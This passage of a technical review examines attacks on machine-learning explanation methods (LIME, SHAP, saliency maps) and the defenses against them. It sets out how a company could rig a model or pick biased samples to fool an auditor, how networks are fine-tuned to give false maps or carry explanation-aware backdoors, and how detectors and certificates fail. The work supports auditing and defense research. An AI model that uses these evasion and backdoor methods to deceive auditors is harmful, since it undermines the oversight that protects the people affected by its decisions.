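3. measures the distance $d_{\text{same}}$ to the farthest neighbor with the same decision, and the distance $d_{\text{other}}$ to the farthest neighbor with the other decision;
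4. computes the score

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

If none of the neighbors has the same decision, $d_{\text{same}}$ counts as infinite and the score is 0, the most abnormal value. If all of them have the same decision, the score is 1.

CAD-Detect uses these scores to decide whether a company is scaffolding. The auditor scores some held-out real records and the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes of them. She then measures the area between the two cumulative distributions, which amounts to the real records' average score minus the altered copies' average. If the difference exceeds a threshold, she concludes that the company has rigged the model.

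CAD-Defend tries to recover the correct explanation. It discards queries with low scores, generates new ones to replace them, and runs the explainer on the rest.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested both on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues used. The table shows CAD-Detect's difference in average scores, with a harmless model that uses a single column.

| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, scaffolding | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, scaffolding |
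|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 does. That window is about as wide as the standard deviation between repeated runs, and the researchers found it by looking at the same results it was meant to separate. An auditor with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold in advance, and a small error could make her accuse an honest company or clear a dishonest one. The models were also very simple rules. A real credit model has a much more irregular boundary between approval and refusal, so many queries might get low scores even if the model is honest.

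CAD-Defend did well in most tests. On COMPAS, when the harmless model used two decoys, the attack reduced the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.10 between LIME's scores and the columns the model used. The defense restored it to 0.31. For SHAP on German Credit, the attack lowered the correlation from 0.24 to 0.12, and the defense raised it to 0.27. The main exception was LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where the defense made the sensitive column rank second more often but did not make it rank first more often.

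### What an informed company could try

These experiments used Slack's attack as published, which takes no account of KNN-CAD, so the test was static.

Detection was probably easier because the harmless model followed a random decoy, and so contradicted the biased model about half the time. An informed company could choose a harmless model whose contradictions are less noticeable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that home district matches race for 90 percent of people, and the harmless model decides by district. LIME alters the columns independently, so many of its queries combine one race with the other race's usual district. Such a query is about equally far from real records of both races, so its neighbors have mixed decisions and neither answer looks abnormal. The explanation would then name district instead of race. This might still raise suspicions of indirect discrimination, but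 a company that uses race directly would probably prefer it.

KNN-CAD generally handles mixed neighborhoods poorly because, with these settings, its score depends on distances and ignores how many neighbors agree. If 14 neighbors share the record's decision, the farthest at a distance of 1, and the only one that disagrees is at 0.5, the score is 0.33. If instead 14 neighbors disagree and the only one that agrees is at 0.5, the score is 0.67. The second record looks more normal, although almost all its neighbors got the other decision.

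The ten detectors of adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner bypassed had also looked better in static tests. But CAD-Detect has a sounder basis than those that relied on quirks of a dataset, because scaffolding works only if the model treats queries and real cases differently. The auditor can combine evidence from thousands of queries, whereas a detector of adversarial examples usually has to judge a single image. The company also has to commit to a model before it sees the auditor's records.

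The company can run the published CAD-Detect algorithm on its own data as often as it likes and adjust the model until it passes. If it can tell that an audit is under way, it can also let the harmless model make all decisions during the audit, for both queries and real cases. The decisions will then be consistent, and CAD-Detect will correctly find no scaffolding. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the company does not know when the audit takes place, and they advise auditors to limit the rate of their queries to avoid arousing suspicion.

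### An attacker who rigs only some decisions

Carmichael and Scheirer say they did not consider an adversary who uses the attack irregularly. They cite Schneider and colleagues, who found that manipulated explanations can be hard to detect when they are infrequent.

CAD-Detect averages over all records, so it can miss an attack that affects only a few of them. Suppose a lender treats most applicants fairly and discriminates only against those from one town, who make up 5 percent of applicants. For everyone else, the harmless model handles both the real cases and the queries, so there is nothing to detect. If only 5 percent of queries are affected and the measure falls in proportion, the difference for LIME on COMPAS would be about 0.12 instead of 0.30, close to the 0.11 of an honest model. With SHAP, the auditor can use a threshold of 0 and would then detect the attack once it affected about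 9 percent of queries on COMPAS, or about 29 percent on German Credit.

A lender could also discriminate against randomly chosen applicants. The decisions on their real records would then conflict with the decisions on neighboring records, while the queries would look normal. CAD-Detect raises an alarm only when queries look more abnormal than real records, so an alarm would be less likely.

CAD-Defend should cope better with the lender that targets one town, because it filters the queries for each explanation separately. The auditor would still have to explain a decision about someone from that town. If she picked 60 decisions at random, she would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. LIME makes thousands of queries per explanation, so she could also run CAD-Detect on each applicant separately, but she would then have to allow for false alarms among hundreds of tests. An experiment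 with a selective attacker could show whether either approach works.

### An attack designed around the auditor's test

Slack's attacker could not prepare for CAD-Detect because scaffolding was developed first. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, by Gabriel Laberge and colleagues, shows how much an attacker can gain by preparing for a known test.

The auditor uses SHAP to explain why a model's average output differs between two groups, such as men and women. A large score for the sensitive column would show that the model uses it directly. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor its model's outputs for everyone but complete records for only a sample from each group. The auditor uses two standard statistical tests to check whether the outputs in each sample look like a random draw from the full list.

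The company tries different sampling weights, runs these tests on each in advance, and keeps the most favorable of those the tests would rarely detect.

In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the median reduction in the sensitive column's score was about 90 percent on COMPAS and on a set of bank marketing data. It was about 50 percent on census income data and on Communities and Crime, although one attack on these two datasets reached 90 percent. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation, although they were properly calibrated, with false alarms for 3.8 to 5.0 percent of honest samples.

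An earlier attack on SHAP's reference data used a genetic algorithm that did not account for such tests. When Laberge and colleagues tried it, the tests systematically detected it. An auditor who had tried only this attack would have concluded that her tests worked.

The tests miss the fraud because they examine only the model's outputs, while SHAP's scores also depend on which columns produced those outputs. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 for anyone who is white or has a high income, and 0.2 for everyone else. The auditor compares a low-income Black applicant with a sample of white applicants, and the gap between their outputs is 0.6. When the comparison is with a low-income white applicant, SHAP attributes the whole gap to race. When it is with a high-income white applicant, SHAP splits the gap equally between race and income. Race therefore gets 75 percent of the gap if half the sample has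 a high income, but 50 percent if the company picks only people with high incomes. Every white applicant has an output of 0.8, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two samples.

The auditor could prevent this by choosing the sample herself. She has a list of outputs for every record, so she could pick 200 entries at random, ask for those records, and query the model to check that each one produces the listed output. To cheat, the company would then have to invent records that produce those outputs. This is probably better than using a more sensitive test, because the company could run that test in advance too.

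### Altered weights

Instead of adding a detector, an attacker can change a neural network's weights so that its maps are wrong for every input. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tune a trained network with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification loss and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is small when the maps look the way the attacker wants. The maps might highlight the border of every picture, for instance, or give low scores to the pixels that originally ranked highest.

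They tested this on three ImageNet networks. The attack made Grad-CAM highlight the image border on 82 to 97 percent of 10,000 validation images. In pictures containing both an elephant and a fire truck, it made LRP show one object's map for the other about 95 percent of the time in VGG19, but almost never in DenseNet121. The rigged networks lost at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, so an auditor who has never seen the original network would have no reason to find their accuracy suspicious.

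To test possible defenses, Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the rigged and original networks, since noise can reveal some adversarial examples. Both networks lost accuracy in much the same way, and the rigged network's maps mostly stayed wrong. They also started from an adversarially trained network and continued that training during the manipulation. The attack still succeeded, because adversarial training protects against an attacker who controls the input rather than the training. The network kept its resistance to altered images.

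SmoothGrad was more promising. To get a visibly wrong SmoothGrad map from VGG19, the attacker had to give up about 10 points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. But the researchers targeted the plain gradient map and then looked at how the SmoothGrad map changed. An attacker who put SmoothGrad itself in the loss might get the same result with a smaller loss of accuracy.

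Another experiment by Heo and colleagues suggests a way to detect this kind of rigging. They removed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. The *original* map's order lowered the rigged network's score as fast as it lowered the original network's, so the rigged network still relied on roughly the same pixels. The rigged map's order lowered the score more slowly than a random order did. An auditor can run this check without the original network by comparing the map she receives with random removal. Heo and colleagues used the check to show that the rigged maps were wrong and did not propose it as a defense. An attacker who expected it could train the network to react to images with missing parts in a way that supports the false map. Such images look unusual, so the network could learn to recognize them, much as a scaffolded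 model recognizes queries.

A rigged network is hard to repair by fine-tuning it until its maps look sensible. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that guiding training with correct explanations is very similar to what an attacker does to manipulate a model. The training may teach the network to rely on the right features, or it may only produce a more convincing false map.

### Projecting the map onto realistic directions

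*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why someone can change a network's attribution maps so freely without changing its outputs, and uses this analysis to derive a defense.

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. From any photograph, relatively few directions lead to other realistic photographs, and many more lead to noise. Training determines how the output changes along the realistic directions but constrains it little along the others. A gradient map includes both kinds of direction, so an attacker can change the map by altering the gradient in the unrealistic directions, without affecting the output for any real image.

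Anders and colleagues prove that if the data vary in only $d$ of $D$ directions, then for any target map there is a second classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose own map is within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the target. This assumes that every score is between −0.5 and 0.5. If 784-pixel images vary in about 30 directions, this error is at most about 0.04.

They illustrate this with a bank's model that bases loans on gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third column for taxes, which are always 40 percent of income. Since $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the model without changing any decision. The weights, and so the gradient map, become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look irrelevant.

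The defense removes the part of the map that points in unrealistic directions. In the example, no real applicant can move in the direction (0, 0.4, −1), so the auditor subtracts the map's component in that direction. The last column below shows what happens if her estimate of the tax rate is slightly wrong, at 39 percent.

| Column | Original map | Rigged map | Either map after projection | Rigged map, projected with the wrong tax rate |
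|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.09 | 8.77 |
| Taxes | 0 | −1,000 | 0.03 | 3.42 |

With the correct rate, the projection undoes the manipulation completely. Taxes also get a small score even though the original model ignores them, which can happen with conditional Shapley values.

With the wrong rate, income appears almost ten times as important as gender, because the false part of the map is so large that even a small remainder of it outweighs the true part. An auditor with exact tax records would not make this mistake, but for images she can only estimate the realistic directions. The attacker is also limited, because real images don't lie exactly on a flat surface, so very large changes in the unrealistic directions will also affect the outputs for real data.

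For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues estimated the directions by fitting a 30-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbors in the training set. This did not work for CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbors can look completely different from it. Instead, they trained autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, and used the directions in which the reconstruction could vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe this approach as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets such as ImageNet.

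In a static test, they first rigged the ordinary maps to show the number 42. The rigged maps had a structural similarity of around 0.8 to this target, and the networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. After projection, the maps of the original and rigged networks looked very similar.

They also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew about the projection and trained the network to put the 42 in the projected map. They report that the projected maps were considerably more robust than ordinary ones, even when they more than doubled the weight of the map in the attacker's loss. This is better evidence than exists for CAD-Detect. The theory also gives a good reason to expect this robustness, since two classifiers that agree on all realistic inputs must have the same projected gradient.

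Still, the attacker used the same learning rate against both kinds of map and had only one target. The theory also doesn't rule out a successful attack in practice. A real attacker only has to match the original outputs on a finite set of images, so the network's gradient could still change in realistic directions between those images. The attack also didn't target the auditor's estimate of those directions. An attacker who knew where that estimate was poor could put most of the false map there.

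### Backdoors

An auditor can find the manipulations described so far by examining ordinary inputs. Explanation-aware backdoors are harder to find this way because the network behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) fine-tune a network on clean images and images with a small added square. They train it to keep its original maps for the clean images and produce the attacker's map for those with the square. They describe three versions: *fooling* changes only the map, *red herring* changes both the map and the prediction, and *full disguise* changes only the prediction.

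On CIFAR-10, a red-herring attack on Grad-CAM changed the prediction for every triggered image and drew a square on the explanation map. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9 to 91.7 percent. One network could hold four triggers, each with its own false map. In the fooling attack, the trigger covered 1.6 percent of the image.

Testing such a network on clean images reveals very little. Some defenders have used explanations to look for ordinary backdoors, assuming that the map will highlight the trigger. Noppel and colleagues report that full disguise can defeat such detectors. It is effectively an adaptive attack on them, since it trains the network to hide the sign they look for.

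### Removing the parameters that may hold a backdoor

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, try to disable these backdoors without finding the trigger or retraining the network. Their defense concerns batch normalization, a step that many image networks apply after each convolutional layer. It standardizes the activations $Z$ in each channel, then rescales and shifts them:

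$$Z_{out}=\gamma\,\frac{Z-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The network stores the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ from training and learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The three researchers compared the weights of 36 attacked networks with those of the originals. With batch normalization, the backdoor changed the main weights only slightly. The main weights changed much more when the researchers froze $\gamma$ and $\beta$ or removed batch normalization. They concluded that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ help hold the backdoor.

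Their defense, Channel-Wise Feature Normalization (CFN), discards all four stored quantities when the network is in use. It standardizes each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch of images and omits the rescaling and shifting. They report that across the three types of attack, CFN reduced the success rate of attacks on the prediction by about 99 percent and the mean squared error between the original and attacked maps by 91 percent. For gradient maps under the fooling attack on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 0.13 to 0.03. Training with softplus, which smooths the network, helped Grad-CAM much less, and the median rank correlation with the original map stayed below 0.3.

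In these experiments, the attacker planted the backdoor in a network with ordinary batch normalization, and the defender replaced the normalization layers afterwards. The attacker had no reason to keep the backdoor out of parameters that the defender would discard, so the experiments did not test the defense against an adaptive attacker.

Kadir and colleagues found that networks without batch normalization, or without its learned parameters, are still vulnerable to the attacks. An attacker who knows about the defense could therefore freeze $\gamma$ and $\beta$ while planting the backdoor, which would force it into the main weights. She could also add CFN to the network before planting the backdoor, so that she trains one that works with it. CFN is differentiable, so this would require no new technique.

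CFN might still make the attack harder. It calculates the mean and variance from the current batch, so a trigger's effect may depend on which other images the defender processes in the same batch. The attacker would have to train for many different batches, as attackers do against defenses that make random choices. A backdoor in the main weights would also change those weights more, which a defender might notice by comparing them with a clean copy of the network, but a defender who had a clean copy could use it instead.

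## Certificates: guarantees against every attacker within a limit

Many of the tests described so far cannot distinguish a strong defense from a weak attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those nobody has tried. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network's weights, the explainer and the proof itself, as long as she stays within the limit.

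Most certificates for attribution maps adapt randomized smoothing, which was developed to protect predictions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) classifies many noisy copies of an image and reports the most common class. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy copies of the original and altered images largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. This holds for any network, however large.

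### Certified uniform smoothing

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average an explainer's maps over random changes to the image. They draw each change $\eta$ uniformly from a ball of radius $r$, meaning all changes with a Euclidean length of at most $r$. If $g$ is the ordinary map, the smoothed map is

$$h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\|\eta\|\le r}\,[\,g(x+\eta)\,]$$

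An attacker who moves the image by a length of up to $\epsilon$ also moves the ball. The two balls overlap, and the overlap contributes equally to both averages, so only the parts outside it can make the maps differ. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two. If no ordinary map is longer than $M$, the smoothed map can move by at most $MV_U/V_S$. From this, Wang and Kong derive a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is one minus the cosine distance:

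$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}$$

To compute the bound, the defender draws 100,000 random changes, averages the resulting maps and measures the length of the average. The volumes are calculated from $\epsilon$, $r$ and the number of input values $d$. Wang and Kong estimate that sampling makes the bound uncertain by about 0.0001 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet. Each ImageNet image takes about 15 seconds.

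For MNIST with $\epsilon=0.5$, they report a bound of 0.30 for an ordinary network at $r=0.5$ and 0.51 at $r=3.5$. At the larger radius, the bound is 0.59 for a network trained with IG-NORM and 0.64 for one trained with IGR. IGR is an earlier method of theirs that penalizes changes in the map's direction. The ImageNet bounds lie between 0.17 and 0.30.

These figures do not hold up when one works a radius through the formula. With many input values, the volume ratio is very nearly

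$$\frac{V_U}{V_S}\approx 2\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d+2}}{2r}\right)-1\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. An MNIST image has $d=784$. For $r=3.5$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the term in parentheses is 2.0 and the ratio is 1.91, so 95.5 percent of each ball lies outside the other. The balls are large compared with the distance between them, but in 784 dimensions a ball has very little of its volume far from the center in any one direction. The average map can't be longer than $M$, so the bound is at most $1/\sqrt{1+1.91^2}=0.46$. All three reported values at this radius are higher.

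One possible reason is that $M$ was set too low. Wang and Kong used Integrated Gradients, which they call well-bounded because its scores add up to a difference in the model's output. But large positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum, so the sum does not limit the map's length.

The theorem itself is also wrong. Suppose an explainer returns one fixed map everywhere in the first ball and the same map with all signs reversed everywhere else. At the altered image, 4.5 percent of the second ball gives the original map and 95.5 percent gives its reverse, so the smoothed map there is −0.91 times the original. The cosine similarity is therefore −1, although the formula gives a lower bound of 0.46.

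The error is that the proof treats a shift at right angles to the original map as the worst case, whereas a shift that also points partly backward turns the map further. The correct bound is

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-\frac{M^2V_U^2}{\|h(x)\|^2V_S^2}}$$

and it applies only if $MV_U/V_S$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$. Otherwise the attacker might shrink the map to nothing or reverse it. Whenever the original formula gives less than 0.71, the condition fails, and every bound quoted above is below 0.71.

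The method still gives a guarantee, but only for much smaller changes. Wang and Kong report that at $r=3.5$ the similarity on MNIST stays above 0.9 for changes up to a length of 0.40. The corrected formula reduces this limit to at most 0.07, and a sharper argument raises it to about 0.1. A change of length 0.07 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel by less than one of the 255 intensity steps.

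They also checked their bounds by attacking images 200,000 times, and no map fell below the bound. This test could not make up for the problem in the proof, because the attack optimized the wrong loss. It tried to push pixels out of the top ranks, whereas the bound concerns cosine similarity. Even with the right loss, relying on attacks to support a certificate would give up its main advantage.

### Counting how often a pixel ranks high

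Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) published a theoretical guarantee for attribution robustness in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, five years before Wang and Kong described theirs as the first. Their guarantee gives a minimum number of the top $K$ pixels that will stay in the top $K$. They also mention a certificate by Lee and colleagues, which finds the region around an image where a ReLU network is linear, so its gradient map is constant.

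Levine and colleagues first tried to certify SmoothGrad with each noisy copy's map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the guarantees were nearly useless. Clipping the highest 1 percent of scores made the guarantees useful, which suggests that a few extreme scores had pushed the others close to zero. Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives a pixel a score of 1 if it ranks in, for example, the top 10 percent of a noisy copy's map, and 0 otherwise. The pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it ranked that high.

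If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has length $\rho$, she can lower one pixel's share by at most $\rho/\sigma$ standard deviations and raise another's by the same amount. A pixel with share $z$ therefore stays ahead of every pixel whose share is at most

$$L(z)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels survive if the pixel ranked $i$ stays ahead of the one ranked $2K-i$ in this sense. Suppose $K=100$ and the defender wants to guarantee that 60 pixels survive. If fewer than 60 survived, at least 41 newcomers would have entered the top 100. At least one of them must have started at rank 141 or below and overtaken a pixel from the first 60. With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.2$, if the 60th pixel has a share of 90 percent, the 140th can have at most 84 percent for the guarantee to hold.

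This assumes that the defender knows the exact shares. With 50 noisy copies, the upper end of SmoothGrad's usual range, each share on an ImageNet image could be off by 0.395, so two pixels' shares would have to differ by at least 0.79 before anything was certain. With 8,192 copies, the possible error falls to 0.031, and the 140th pixel's share in the example would have to be at most 76 percent.

Levine and colleagues obtained useful guarantees on ImageNet for changes of length 0.03. They also attacked CIFAR-10 maps with much larger changes, for which the certificate was loose. In these attacks, a version of Sparsified SmoothGrad was more robust than SmoothGrad and about as robust as Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients. Yet the best certificate for Quadratic SmoothGrad on ImageNet guaranteed only 0.02 percent of the top pixels. A poor certificate may therefore mean only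 that the proof technique is poorly suited to the method.

The paper also reports that on MNIST, an adversarially trained network's gradient maps kept 58.5 percent of their top pixels under attack, compared with 57.3 percent for an ordinary network. So ordinary adversarial training may not make certificates unnecessary, despite its success with Grad-CAM.

### Certifying individual pixels

A guaranteed overlap of 60 percent doesn't tell a doctor *which* 60 percent of the highlighted pixels she can rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a verdict for each pixel. They run any explainer on 100 noisy copies of the image and record whether each pixel is among the top $K$ percent. If they can establish that it is in the top group for more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, they certify it as important. If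 it is outside the top group that often, they certify it as unimportant, and they mark all other pixels gray. The certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With their usual settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, this is $0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$. They also test radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require more noise.

The proof guarantees only that the majority for a certified pixel stays on the same side within this radius, although the theorem they rely on is worded as if the pixel's verdict could not change at all. A pixel that ranks high in 76 percent of noisy copies could drop to 51 percent, which would turn it gray. An attacker may therefore be able to turn parts of the map gray, but can't get a pixel certified as important on one image and unimportant on the other.

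A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At $\tau=0.95$, no explainer had any certified pixels, because 100 copies were too few. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95 percent would rank high in all 100 copies 0.6 percent of the time, and Anani and colleagues allow an error of only 0.1 percent.

The tests covered 12 explainers on five ImageNet networks, with 100 images. For maps computed at the input layer, most gradient-based explainers, including Integrated Gradients, had almost no certified pixels. LRP and RISE did best overall. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the effects. It needs 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one image takes 600,000 runs of the network.

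The same idea works for other yes-or-no outputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses it to certify which components of a network belong to the circuit responsible for a concept, even if someone makes limited edits to the example data.

### What the guarantees leave out

Attackers usually make far larger changes than these certificates cover. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8 intensity steps gives a perturbation of length 12.2. That is about 120 times the radius Anani and colleagues usually use and 55 times their largest. Within their usual radius of 0.10, an attacker can change one value by 25 steps, or about 650 values by one step each.

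More noise would extend the radius, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, too much destroys information about the class. Certifying a length of 12.2 at $\tau=0.75$ would require noise on each value with a standard deviation 18 times the distance from black to white. The general stability theorem for SmoothGrad had the same difficulty. Larger certified radii will probably require a different kind of proof or networks trained to tolerate noise.

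The limit also excludes most non-additive changes. A certificate covers a shift or recoloring only if the total pixel change is within the radius, and even a barely visible shift of one sharp edge usually far exceeds it. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead limits how many features the attacker alters, whatever the size of each change. It applies to classifiers that combine predictions from random groups of features, and guarantees that if the attacker changes the label, the explanation will list at least a certain number of the altered features. This protects against an explanation-preserving attacker, who could benefit from a guarantee of stable maps.

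None of these certificates detects a rigged model. If a company has trained a network to give false maps, the certificate may correctly show that the false maps are stable. The certificates don't cover backdoors either, because a trigger can change the image by more than the certified limit. A small square like those Kadir and colleagues tried to neutralize can turn 16 pixels of a color image from black to white, which is a change of length 6.9.

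It is also unclear how well the certified map describes the original model. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, point out that smoothing-based guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate. A defender can keep the original classifier's accuracy by smoothing only the map, but the map then describes an average over noisy images, as with SmoothGrad. Wang and Kong found little loss of map quality on 5,000 ImageNet images. Their test measures how much of the relevance falls on the correct picture in a grid of several, and the smoothed maps scored 0.409, compared with 0.402 for the originals.

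That result may not carry over to the amount of noise required for a useful certificate. At the largest radius in their main ImageNet tests, 3.5, the noise changes each value by only about 2 intensity steps. Under the corrected formula, guaranteeing a similarity of 0.9 against a change of length 0.5 requires a radius of at least 350, where the noise on each value is nearly as large as the distance from black to white.

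### Whether stability is worth having alone

Constant maps are a problem for certificates too. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient saliency and guided backpropagation at a convolutional network's last layer, both had very high certification rates, but the maps were nearly constant grid patterns. In grids of four pictures, the maps highlighted the correct one no better than chance.

If a tiny change to a scan alters how the network reaches its answer, an accurate map should show this. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual notion of attributional robustness largely ignores differences in the model's outputs, which can make a weakness in the network look like a fault in the explainer.

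Defenders of stability see it as a minimum requirement. There is no agreed correct map to compare an explanation with, but researchers can prove that a map is stable. Levine and colleagues add that other software often uses the maps, for example to mark signs of disease in photographs of the retina. If an invisible change to the image can move those marks, the result is unreliable even if the explainer works perfectly on unaltered images.

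Jin and colleagues make a similar case for a different kind of stability, in which adding features to an explanation should not change the prediction. In one example, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for a network to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more changed the prediction to "coral reef". A user would want to know this whether or not LIME had computed its scores correctly. Their method estimates how often random additions preserve the prediction, and about 150 samples are enough to get within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 90 percent confidence. The estimate is informative and takes little computation, but it does not protect against an attacker, who would look for the rare additions that change the prediction.

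The argument for stability is persuasive as long as nobody treats a certificate as evidence that the map is right. Anani and colleagues report localization and the effect of deleting the certified pixels alongside the certification rate. The grid patterns show why adding only one of these checks may not be enough. Deleting the pixels that the patterns marked sharply lowered the network's confidence, as it would for a good explanation, but probably because the deletions themselves disrupted the image. Only the localization test showed that the patterns were poor explanations.

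## How an attribution defense should be tested

The survey by Baniecki and Biecek lists the datasets, models and explainers used in each defense's experiments. The table below compares the main defenses by who attacked them, what the attacker knew and which changes they could make. "Untested" means no informed attacker has tried to beat the defense, even if its proposers ran other tests.

| Defense | Tested by | What the attacker knew | Permitted changes | Outcome |
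|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, β-smoothing, Uniform Gradient | Dombrowski and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | everything | small additive changes | Held in part |
| Smoothed maps in general | Ajalloeian and colleagues | everything | additive changes plus shifts and recoloring | Broken, outside the original limits |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Hahnemann and colleagues | everything | up to 8 intensity steps per pixel | Held for Grad-CAM |
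| RAR, FAR | Hahnemann and colleagues | everything | up to 8 steps | Broken or held, depending on the attack used in training |
| ATEX, CRC | Hahnemann and colleagues | everything | up to 8 steps | Broken for about a third of maps |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | Wang and colleagues | everything | up to 16 steps | Small benefit |
| Averaged explainers | Rieger and Hansen | everything | additive, no fixed limit | Held in part |
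| MeTFA | Gan and colleagues | everything | small additive changes | Held in part; untested with LIME |
| gLIME, gSHAP, CTGAN-LIME | their proposers | the sampler | replacing the model | Some versions broken, others held in part |
| SHLIME | Chauhan and colleagues | LIME and SHAP, but not the combination | replacing the model | Untested |
| CAD-Detect, CAD-Defend | Carmichael and Scheirer | not the defense | replacing the model | Untested |
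| Output tests for SHAP's reference records | Laberge and colleagues | the tests | choosing the records | Broken |
| Projection onto realistic directions | Anders and colleagues | the projection | retraining the weights | Held against one target |
| Channel-Wise Feature Normalization | Kadir and colleagues | not the defense | planting a backdoor | Untested |
| Certificates | Levine and colleagues; Anani and colleagues; Wang and Kong | everything | very small changes | Held by proof, though Wang and Kong's published bound is wrong |

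### Where the record repeats and where it differs

Much of this resembles the history of defenses against adversarial examples. The RBF version of gLIME worked perfectly on two datasets until the attacker retrained her detector, which made the defense useless. In the broadest re-test, defenses built for attribution maps mostly did no better than ordinary adversarial training. Several informed attacks also had faults familiar from work on adversarial examples, such as running too few steps or trying only one learning rate.

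Re-tests by other teams are rarer, though. Apart from smoothing and the defenses that retrain a network, nearly every informed attack came from the team that proposed the defense. Even in research on adversarial examples, only about one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

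Informed attackers often pushed defended classifiers down to the accuracy of undefended ones, whereas the attribution defenses smoothing, averaging and MeTFA kept a modest advantage. This may be because rearranging thousands of scores is harder than changing one label. But the attacks on attributions were also weaker than the best attacks on classifiers, which probably explains some of the advantage.

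Many attribution defenses also face attacks from the company that owns the model, an attacker that rarely appears in work on adversarial examples. A limit on pixel changes does not restrain this attacker.

### A procedure adapted from classifiers

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide for classifiers, but most of it also applies to attribution maps. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defense could pass every item and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails at least one. Still, each item would have exposed a flaw in some defense that later failed.

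The checks can reveal problems before anyone writes a new attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied them to Sabre, a defense that filters adversarial noise out of the input. In Sabre's original evaluation, an attack with 100 steps did less damage than an attack with one step, which shouldn't happen if the longer attack is working. The evaluation also reported 30 percent robust accuracy for adversarial training in a setting where the correct figure is over 90 percent.

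To see how the procedure works for maps, suppose a hospital classifies images of 224 × 224 pixels with a relu network. To protect its saliency maps, it

1. makes 20 copies of each image, each moved by a random whole number of pixels, up to 4 in either direction horizontally and vertically;
2. computes a saliency map for each copy and moves the map back;
3. takes the median of each pixel's 20 scores;
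4. rounds the result to ten levels for display.

So far the hospital has run only a static test, in which it ran Dombrowski's attack on the plain saliency maps, applied its defense to the altered images, and found that the maps looked normal again.

**Threat model.** The hospital has to state a claim that an experiment could disprove. It might claim that an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8 intensity levels, without changing the diagnosis, cannot make the map highlight a region of her choice. It should assume that she knows the network, the four steps and the range of shifts.

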